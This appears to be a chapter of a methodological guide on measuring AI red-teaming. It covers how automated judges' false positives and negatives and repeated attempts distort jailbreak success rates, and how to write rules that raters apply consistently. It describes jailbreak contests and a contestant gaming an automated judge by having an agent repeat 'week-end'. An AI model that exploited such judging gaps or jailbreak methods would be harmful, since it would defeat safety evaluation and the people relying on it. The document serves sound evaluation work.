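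Errors by the automated judge may have caused Timm and colleagues' leaderboard of models to undercount universal jailbreaks in biology. Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the judge by labelling 600 replies by hand. In biology, it had missed 21 of the 61 real successes, or 34%. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the questions in a subject. If the judge missed 34% of every jailbreak's successes, even one that always worked would score only 66% on average. The miss rate must have varied, because some biology jailbreaks did pass on an older model. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but they compared the judge's errors across models and concluded that these didn't change the comparison.

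### When real failures are rare

Even a judge much more accurate than the one in the *Agentic Security* example can produce mostly false reports if few attacks succeed. Suppose 2% of attacks on the museum's chatbot succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The reported success rate is then:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed and the judge accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 that fail. Only 18 of the 67 reported successes are real, or about 27%. This isn't far-fetched. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

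Triage staff therefore have to read nearly four reports to find each real failure. A more sensitive judge would hardly help, because if it caught all 20 real failures but still made 49 false reports, only 29% of its reports would be real. Cutting the original judge's FPR from 5% to 1% would raise the share to about 65%. Staff could also pass the 67 reports to a second judge with the same error rates. If the two judges' mistakes were independent, about 87% of the remaining reports would be real, but the second judge would miss about two more real failures.

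The two successes that the first judge missed are much harder to find. They are among 933 unflagged conversations, so staff reading these at random would find about one success per 470 conversations. Missing them may be acceptable for a riddle, but it wouldn't be for a weapons recipe. A developer worried about a catastrophe may therefore prefer a judge that misses fewer successes, even if it raises many more false alarms.

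False positives can also hide progress. If the museum's fix halves the true success rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%, because most of the reported successes were false positives, which the fix doesn't affect.

The museum could try to correct for this by rearranging the formula:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the right error rates, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02. But the result is very sensitive to the FPR. If the museum believed the FPR was 4%, it would calculate a true success rate of 3.1%, and if it believed 6%, 0.8%. A small human check can't measure the FPR precisely enough. In biology, FAR.AI's judge made no false positives on the 19 replies that people labelled as failures, yet the 95% confidence interval for its FPR ran from 0% to 16.8%.

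Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the share of reported successes that are real. In the museum's case, this gives 1.8% instead of 2%, because it removes the false reports without adding back the successes the judge missed. It would be much less accurate if the judge were one of Gao's chat models that miss most successes.

### How more tries raise the rate

If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding each time and the attacker makes *K* independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is:

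1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. With the 392 responses in the Llama 2 study, the chance rises to 98%, even though neither the attack nor the attacker's skill has improved.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, so it describes people poorly, because they learn from their failures. It can also mislead if *p* is an average across riddles. Suppose one chatbot has a 2.5% chance per attempt of leaking the answer to each of the museum's forty riddles, while a second always leaks one answer and never leaks the other thirty-nine. On average, one attempt at every riddle would get one answer from either chatbot. After 100 attempts at every riddle, the first chatbot would have leaked about 37 answers and the second only one.

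Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment on two Llama 2 models. They varied the settings that control how random the replies are, and sampled 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness, because more prompts had some small chance of success.

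Repeating a prompt can therefore look like a clever attack. On one of the Llama 2 models, the researchers sent each of the 160 doubtful prompts 50 times unchanged, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, although with a different judge. The researchers argue that anyone who claims a new method works over many tries should first show that it beats simple repetition.

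More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, then after 50 attempts per request it will have counted 39.5% of the requests as successes even if every attempt failed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this seems to have happened to a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

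A single contest can produce several rates, and the number of tries explains much of the difference between them. The figures in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* yield three rates for Gray Swan's 2025 contest for AI agents.

| Unit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attempt | About 3.4% (62,000 of 1.8 million) |
| Session with a model | 12.7% |
| Target behaviour | 100% |

If every success came from a different session, there were about 490,000 sessions with an average of 3.7 attempts each. An attack with a 3.4% chance of success would work at least once in 3.7 independent attempts about 12% of the time, so the first two rates are consistent with each other. The third rate is weak evidence of how hard the agents were to break, because contestants made around 41,000 attempts at each behaviour. With that many attempts, even an attack that worked once in 10,000 tries would have a 98% chance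 of succeeding at least once.

The follow-up contest had a success rate of about 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. These figures are similar to the first contest's, but a rate per submission isn't directly comparable to a rate per session. Dziemian and colleagues explain that contestants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so they could hold back obvious failures. Successful attempts that nobody submitted counted as failures. They also warn that contestants spread their effort unevenly, so the rates don't measure how secure the models would be in real use.

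### Comparing a crowd's rate with a team's

Suppose the museum's visitors spend 200 hours on 6,000 attempts and get 120 answers, covering 36 of the 40 riddles. A hired team spends 80 hours on 200 careful attempts and gets 20 answers, covering 12 riddles. The team succeeds in 10% of its attempts, five times the visitors' 2%, but the visitors get answers to 90% of the riddles, three times the team's 30%.

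The museum could make the comparison fairer by taking a random sample of the visitors' records. A sample with 200 attempts would contain about four successes, against the team's 20. A sample with 80 hours of testing would contain about 48, although several might be answers to the same riddle. The team therefore does better per attempt, but the visitors do better per hour. The museum should sample whole visitors instead of separate attempts, because a person's later attempts build on earlier ones.

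Nguyen and colleagues suggest reporting success at several numbers of attempts, which would show where one approach overtakes another. In their experiment, one attack beat another 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 replies per request and the other only one. When both could generate up to five, the first attack lost 16% to 66%. This change also reduced the number of separate searches in the first attack, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

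Judging can bias the comparison even when the two groups make the same effort. If 2% of each group's attacks succeed and the judge catches 90% of these, but wrongly accepts 5% of the crowd's failures and 1% of the team's, the reported success rates will be 6.7% for the crowd and 2.8% for the team. The judge could easily accept more of the crowd's failures, because contestants who earn prizes for successes have a reason to look for its weaknesses. In the 2025 contest, one task was to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. A contestant had the agent repeat "week-end" a hundred times, and the automated judges accepted this as a success. The organisers found such cases by reading some of the successful submissions, but didn't report how common they were.

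The bias could also go the other way. A judge with little knowledge of chemistry may miss a specialist's real success because it doesn't recognise the answer as dangerous.

Before comparing a crowd's success rate with a team's, an organiser therefore needs to match the following:

| What to match | How a mismatch could mislead |
|---|---|
| The requests, and how hard they are | Visitors choose easy riddles while the team has to attempt all forty |
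| The system's version, settings and safeguards | The team attacks a version with some protections off |
| Tries, time, tools, feedback and when to stop | One group learns at once whether an attack worked |
| The unit, and the treatment of duplicates | One rate counts attempts and the other counts riddles |
| The criterion of success | One group has to meet a stricter standard |
| The number of raters and the voting rule | One group needs a single flag and the other needs three |
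| The judge's error rates on each group's transcripts | The judge wrongly accepts more of one group's failures |

Judging rules can differ within a single study. When Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers, a contestant's attack counted only if the agent also finished its user's task, while an automated attack just had to achieve the attacker's goal.

Tests can match even when their procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests based on one definition. If the museum's team tested in Khmer and the visitors in English, the museum would need judges who could read each language. It would then have to check that both sets of judges applied the same threshold.

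### Appeals and single examples

Contests often let people appeal judging decisions. In the 2025 contest, three language models voted on many of the submissions. Contestants whose submissions failed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and then ask for a decision by a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Contestants had no reason to appeal successes they hadn't earned, so appeals could correct wrongly rejected submissions but were unlikely to correct wrongly accepted ones.

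Such appeals correct only false negatives. In the museum's 1,000 attacks, the judge wrongly rejected two successes and wrongly accepted 49 failures. If appeals restored both successes, the reported rate would rise from 6.7% to 6.9%, further from the true rate of 2%. If contestants also appealed against the 931 correct rejections and won 1% of those appeals, the reported rate would reach about 7.8%. Appeals make a contest fairer to contestants and the list of real successes more complete, but they can make the success rate less accurate. They would also raise a crowd's rate relative to that of a salaried team whose members had no reason to appeal.

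To find attacks that were wrongly accepted, the organiser could have people re-judge a random sample of the accepted attacks, or let the developer challenge them. Someone independent should decide those challenges, because the developer has an interest in rejecting successful attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that none of these conditions applies when testers only want to show that a failure can happen, because one valid example is enough. But a person still has to check that example, because 49 of the judge's 67 reports showed no failure.

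## How to give testers the same definitions

An organiser can measure a judge's mistakes only after deciding which replies were failures. The obvious way to decide is to write a definition and train people to apply it. Writing a definition also means deciding in advance whose idea of harm counts, so this method suits some purposes better than others.

### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of having people label text. In the *prescriptive* approach, the organiser writes one belief into the guidelines, and raters apply it whether or not they share it. In the *descriptive* approach, the organiser asks for each rater's own view.

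The prescriptive approach suits anyone who has to act on a verdict, such as a company enforcing its content policy or a bounty organiser deciding whether to pay. Disagreement then needs fixing, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. The descriptive approach suits an organiser who wants to learn which people object to what. Low agreement is then a problem only if raters were careless.

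Röttger and colleagues complain that most organisers have chosen neither approach, so their ratings neither follow one rule nor represent a range of opinion. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study had some of this problem because it invited people's own views by leaving "harmful" undefined, but used only four raters per attack, far too few to show how views vary across a population.

A proper survey of opinion is expensive. Röttger and colleagues cite one that collected ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 examples. The prescriptive approach needs fewer raters, but whoever writes the guidelines may overlook a minority's view. The guidelines are written down, though, so outsiders can read them and object.

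To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

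Two people giving their own views disagreed on about 26% of posts, compared with 6% for two people using the detailed guidelines. The short definition didn't help. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own views, so they probably relied on their own views too. An organiser who puts a one-sentence definition at the top of a form may wrongly assume that everyone is applying it.

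The improvement may be smaller in red-teaming, where raters often judge a long conversation instead of a single post. Detailed guidelines also aren't always enough. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which more detailed guidelines changed people's labels without necessarily helping, and media bias research in which agreement stayed low despite clear guidelines. Röttger and colleagues recommend telling raters how to choose between the possible verdicts, with explanations and examples.

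### Turning a policy into a rule

Google DeepMind's policy in the STAR study forbade content that "promotes or encourages hatred". Raters disagreed about how this applied to fiction, and much of the dispute was about the word "promote". Weidinger and colleagues report that one rater excused a story about violence against enslaved people because it described the violence without encouraging it. Another excused a story in which two Asian girls overcame prejudice. Other raters thought a story that played on stereotypes could promote those stereotypes.

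Suppose the museum's chatbot also tells children stories, and the museum adopts the same policy. The staff first replace "promote" with something a rater can look for in the text:

*A reply breaks the rule if it presents people's ethnicity, religion or a similar characteristic as a reason to despise, exclude or hurt them. A story does this if its narration or ending supports that view. A character's words alone do not break the rule.*

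They then add borderline examples involving an invented ethnic group, the Hill People. Obvious cases would teach raters little, since people tend to agree on those even with minimal guidelines.

| Story | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A villain calls all Hill People thieves, and the heroine proves him wrong | Not broken | The ending rejects his claim |
| The narrator explains that Hill People are born thieves, and the village happily drives them out | Broken | The narration and the ending support the claim |
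| A grandfather calls Hill People thieves, and nobody answers him | Not broken | Only a character makes the claim |
| The only Hill People in the story are three thieves, and nobody remarks on it | Undecided | The rule doesn't cover it |

The staff should ask people from minority groups to help choose these verdicts, because someone who has heard remarks like the grandfather's may not think the silence is harmless. If the museum still decides the story is acceptable, raters will at least know it considered the objection.

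Next, the staff have raters judge whether a reply broke the rule separately from how bad it was. Otherwise, a rater may excuse a real breach because it seems minor. STAR's scale ran from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't break the rule", so it measured confidence instead of severity. A rater can be certain of a trivial breach and unsure about a serious one. On the museum's form, raters therefore give a verdict, then a severity score if the reply broke the rule, and have a separate box for "not sure".

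The form also asks which part of the rule the rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that most labelling projects lose this information, and proposes recording the guidelines behind each label. If Ana and Ben disagree about a story and both cite the sentence on narration, they probably read that sentence differently. If they cite different sentences, the rule may need to specify which takes priority.

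Ana and Ben then rate the same 40 stories without talking to each other, and agree on 26. If each of them marks half the stories as breaking the rule, kappa is 0.30. Nine of their 14 disagreements are about stories like the one with the three thieves, so the staff add a sentence:

*A story also breaks the rule if every member of a group fits a demeaning stereotype and nothing in the story questions it.*

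Ana and Ben test the new rule on 40 new stories, because reusing the old ones would partly test their memory. This time they agree on 35, and kappa rises to 0.75. With only 40 stories, the margin of error on this agreement rate is about 10 percentage points either way. Small rounds like these are useful for finding out why people disagree, but they don't measure agreement precisely.

A more precise rule also creates new borderline cases, such as a story set entirely among Hill People bandits, which has no other characters to compare them with. The staff can't anticipate every case, so they need to keep measuring agreement once the real work starts.

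Organizers could mix ten stories whose verdicts are already settled into each week's work. A rater who begins to get these wrong has probably stopped applying the rule as defined. Agreement scores on the week's other material are harder to interpret because they also depend on what the material contains. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) calculated Krippendorff's alpha weekly and found that agreement about qualities such as compassion fell when the material was more toxic, because it contained few examples of them.

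The staff should also record which version of the rule produced each verdict. If 12 of 100 old stories violate only the rule's new sentence, the chatbot's failure rate will appear to rise by 12 points even though the chatbot hasn't changed. To compare this month's rate with last month's, someone has to judge last month's stories again under the new version.

### How much training helps

Other labelling projects have reported large gains from rounds like these, though mostly on tasks other than judging harm. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three people looked for unstated claims in political texts. Alpha rose from 0.018 on the first shared set to 0.454 on the third as the researchers refined the guidelines. The sharpest rise came after they specified which controversial subjects counted.

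Two people labelling psychological defences in supportive conversations also came to agree more over time. They met after each round of ten conversations to discuss disagreements and update the guidelines. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) reports that their kappa rose from 0.426 in the second round to 0.642 in the third and 0.667 in the fourth.

Neither project had a comparison group that practised without discussing the guidelines, so practice or easier material may explain part of the gain. A team that stops training as soon as agreement looks good may also have stopped after a lucky round. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), which did deal with harmful content, describes raters repeating their training rounds until they agreed sufficiently. In the study of psychological defences, though, kappa was still 0.639 on the full set of 200 conversations, so most of the gain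 seems to have lasted. (Both people saw the same software's suggested labels in that final stage, which may have helped them agree.)

Retraining people whenever a rule changes is expensive. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends language models partly for this reason, since a model can read the latest definition before every verdict. The majority of human raters and the majority of models disagreed about harmful intent in 91 of 392 conversations. The paper attributes some of these disagreements to people reacting to alarming language without applying the full definition, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target.

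Requiring a named target in the definition of a threat may be right, but a threat without one can still frighten someone. When testers repeatedly depart from a definition in the same way, the organiser should check whether the definition is wrong before replacing the testers.

### When two raters still disagree

STAR used a procedure called *arbitration* for the disagreements that remained. Two people rated each conversation on the four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

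Arbitrators had to meet the same requirements as the original raters. For instance, medical professionals settled medical disputes, and disputes about attacks on a demographic group normally went to a member of that group. In the instructions, arbitrators were asked for their honest opinions and promised that the original raters wouldn't learn of the decision.

The two-step threshold misses some disagreements about the verdict. If one rater chooses "probably broke the rule" and another chooses "probably didn't break the rule", they are only one step apart, so the case never reaches an arbitrator. An organiser who needs a yes-or-no answer should send these cases to arbitration too.

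The explanations can also help the organiser improve the rules. Arbitrators usually agreed with parts of both explanations. In disputes over a rule against promoting dangerous activities, they debated whether bull riding and certain video games were dangerous. If several disputes are about what the same word means, the organiser can define it once instead of paying for arbitration every time.

Weidinger and colleagues judged the quality of the arbitration by reading the explanations. They didn't test whether arbitrators reached better or more repeatable verdicts than an independent third rater would have. Reading both arguments may help an arbitrator notice something, but it also favours the rater who writes more persuasively. An organiser could check for this by sending some disputes to two arbitrators separately.

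STAR's participants spent 1,622 hours on rating and arbitration, slightly more than the 1,614 hours they spent attacking the model. The judging averaged about 12 minutes per conversation.

### Shared harm lists

Organisers who don't want to write every rule themselves can start from a shared list. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers, publishes one of the most detailed as part of its AILuminate benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) defines acceptable and unacceptable replies for 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. Under its principles for difficult cases, raters and red-teamers should apply the policy whatever their personal beliefs, judge the reply rather than the prompt, and send cases they can't decide for further review.

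Under the principle for fiction, characters may say things that the AI system may not say in conversation, so the villain and the grandfather in the museum's examples would probably both be acceptable. The story with the three thieves is harder to judge, because the thieves say nothing hateful. MLCommons lists bias among the hazards that the benchmark doesn't cover, so a rater might have to pass the story even if they considered it harmful.

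The list could have settled the psychiatrists' disagreement about whether a chatbot had to state that it wasn't a professional. AILuminate allows specialised advice if it carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. But under its rules, raters are not supposed to check whether the advice is accurate. Well-trained raters would therefore agree to pass a dangerously wrong medical answer if it had a disclaimer.

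MLCommons also acknowledges that the rules follow US cultural norms and that it didn't hold a public comment period. It wanted clearer guidelines for raters and more frequent meetings to discuss them. AILuminate has since expanded. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and results for 109 models. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) introduced a jailbreak testing method that starts with a taxonomy, to replace the ad hoc tests that had made results hard to defend.

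### Standards still in preparation

Official standards for red-teaming are less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a project registered in April 2025, is meant to cover terminology, how to identify risks, and how to plan and run tests. In August 2026, the German standards body's website still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage. A working group has drafted a companion document, *Part 8*, which will cover the use of red-teaming to assess systems that generate text.

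Several recent guides to AI testing leave out red-teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers only automated benchmarks, though the institute expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excluded red-teaming from its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026). In August, ANSI (2026) reported on another NIST draft, a framework that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, so two organisations could both follow it and still define harm differently.

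NIST's latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026; open for comment until 18 December 2026), is more directly relevant because it aims to establish a common language for attacks on AI systems. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Shared terms would help a company recognise when two testers had used the same type of attack. The company would still need a rule like the museum's to decide whether the resulting story was hateful.

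### A common form for reporting flaws

Open programmes can't easily train thousands of testers, but they can ask everyone to report flaws in the same way. The organisers of DEF CON's 2024 event tried this with the 495 people who tested OLMo. *To Err is AI* describes the three criteria a report had to meet: the flaw mattered, the evidence supported it, and the behaviour contradicted the model's documentation.

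Most participants used a shared web tool, which recorded every prompt and reply in a common format. Nobody could make the model look worse by hiding the prompts it handled well. When the judges spot-checked the data, they found several reports whose arguments didn't match it.

The judges wanted evidence of a *systematic* flaw, or pattern of failure, and they most often rejected reports that showed only one example of a known problem. This frustrated security researchers, because one working example is enough to prove an ordinary software vulnerability. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 reward for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted so many single jailbreaks that the judges stopped accepting them for the $50 reward at the end of the day.

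One security engineer objected to both the original standard and the later restriction, but he learned to document broader failures and eventually earned $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out. The small reward had helped keep him involved. But after the rules changed, a report that would have earned money on the first day could be ineligible on the second, so the numbers of accepted reports on the two days aren't comparable. A trial with a few dozen reports before the event might have revealed the problem.

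The organisers also regretted two omissions from the tool. It had no report template, so the judges had to explain repeatedly what a good report contained. It also did not let participants label each reply as safe or unsafe, which the organisers thought would have been the most useful addition. With those labels, a judge could have seen what share of the replies a tester was claiming as failures, and which verdicts to check.

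A common form doesn't define harm, so the judges still had to decide whether outputs were harmful when the answer depended on the user's intentions or culture. Some depictions of religious figures, for example, are taboo in one place and celebrated in another. Hundreds of people searched for flaws, but only this small panel had to agree on such questions. An organiser can therefore combine an open crowd with consistent judging, as long as the panel has enough time and expertise. At DEF CON, the judges and volunteers gave participants a lot of individual help, which would be difficult to repeat in a much larger programme.

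Using the documentation as the standard also meant that a developer could reduce its number of reported flaws by promising less. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. This counted as a flaw because the documentation had claimed that the model suited all common uses, so the judges changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. The change gave careful users a useful warning, but the model could still give the same advice, and the next person to report it could no longer show that it contradicted the documentation.

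### New harms and expert judgement

Critics of fixed definitions object that testers will stop looking for harms that aren't on the list, and that experts will waste their knowledge following someone else's instructions. AILuminate's treatment of bias and inaccurate medical advice shows that the first worry is justified. Whether the second is justified depends partly on what the organiser fixes. If only the rule for judging results is fixed, a virologist can still attack the model in any way they like, but the rule becomes a problem when they find something dangerous that it doesn't cover.

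An "other" category gives testers somewhere to put such findings, and reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 study often used one. But it can also collect cases that raters found too difficult or didn't bother to classify. The museum could require a short description of the harm and have someone read the descriptions every week. If five people report that the chatbot's riddles frighten small children, the staff can write a rule about frightening replies and check old conversations for the same problem.

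Organisers can also set aside time for testers to explore freely alongside their assigned tasks. This freedom alone may not produce much variety. The 2024 DEF CON participants had little direction, and most still tried to get past the model's safeguards, though the one who noticed the legal advice was looking at the promises in the documentation. STAR's comparison also found that open-ended instructions did not broaden coverage. The museum might therefore pay extra for failures outside its existing categories and invite testers with different backgrounds.

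A third reply to the critics is to publish the spread of ratings with the verdict. For the story with the three thieves, the museum might report that two of three trained raters thought it broke the rule, and that 38 of 100 visitors personally considered it harmful. A developer could act on the verdict, and readers could see that people disagreed.

Collecting both kinds of rating for every story would be expensive. For 1,000 stories, three trained raters would produce 3,000 ratings, and 100 visitors would produce 100,000. The museum could reduce the visitors' ratings to 1,500 by asking them only about the 15 stories its raters disagreed on most. But the raters might all approve a story that many visitors would find offensive, especially if the written rule required them to. The museum should therefore also show visitors a random sample of the stories on which its raters agreed.
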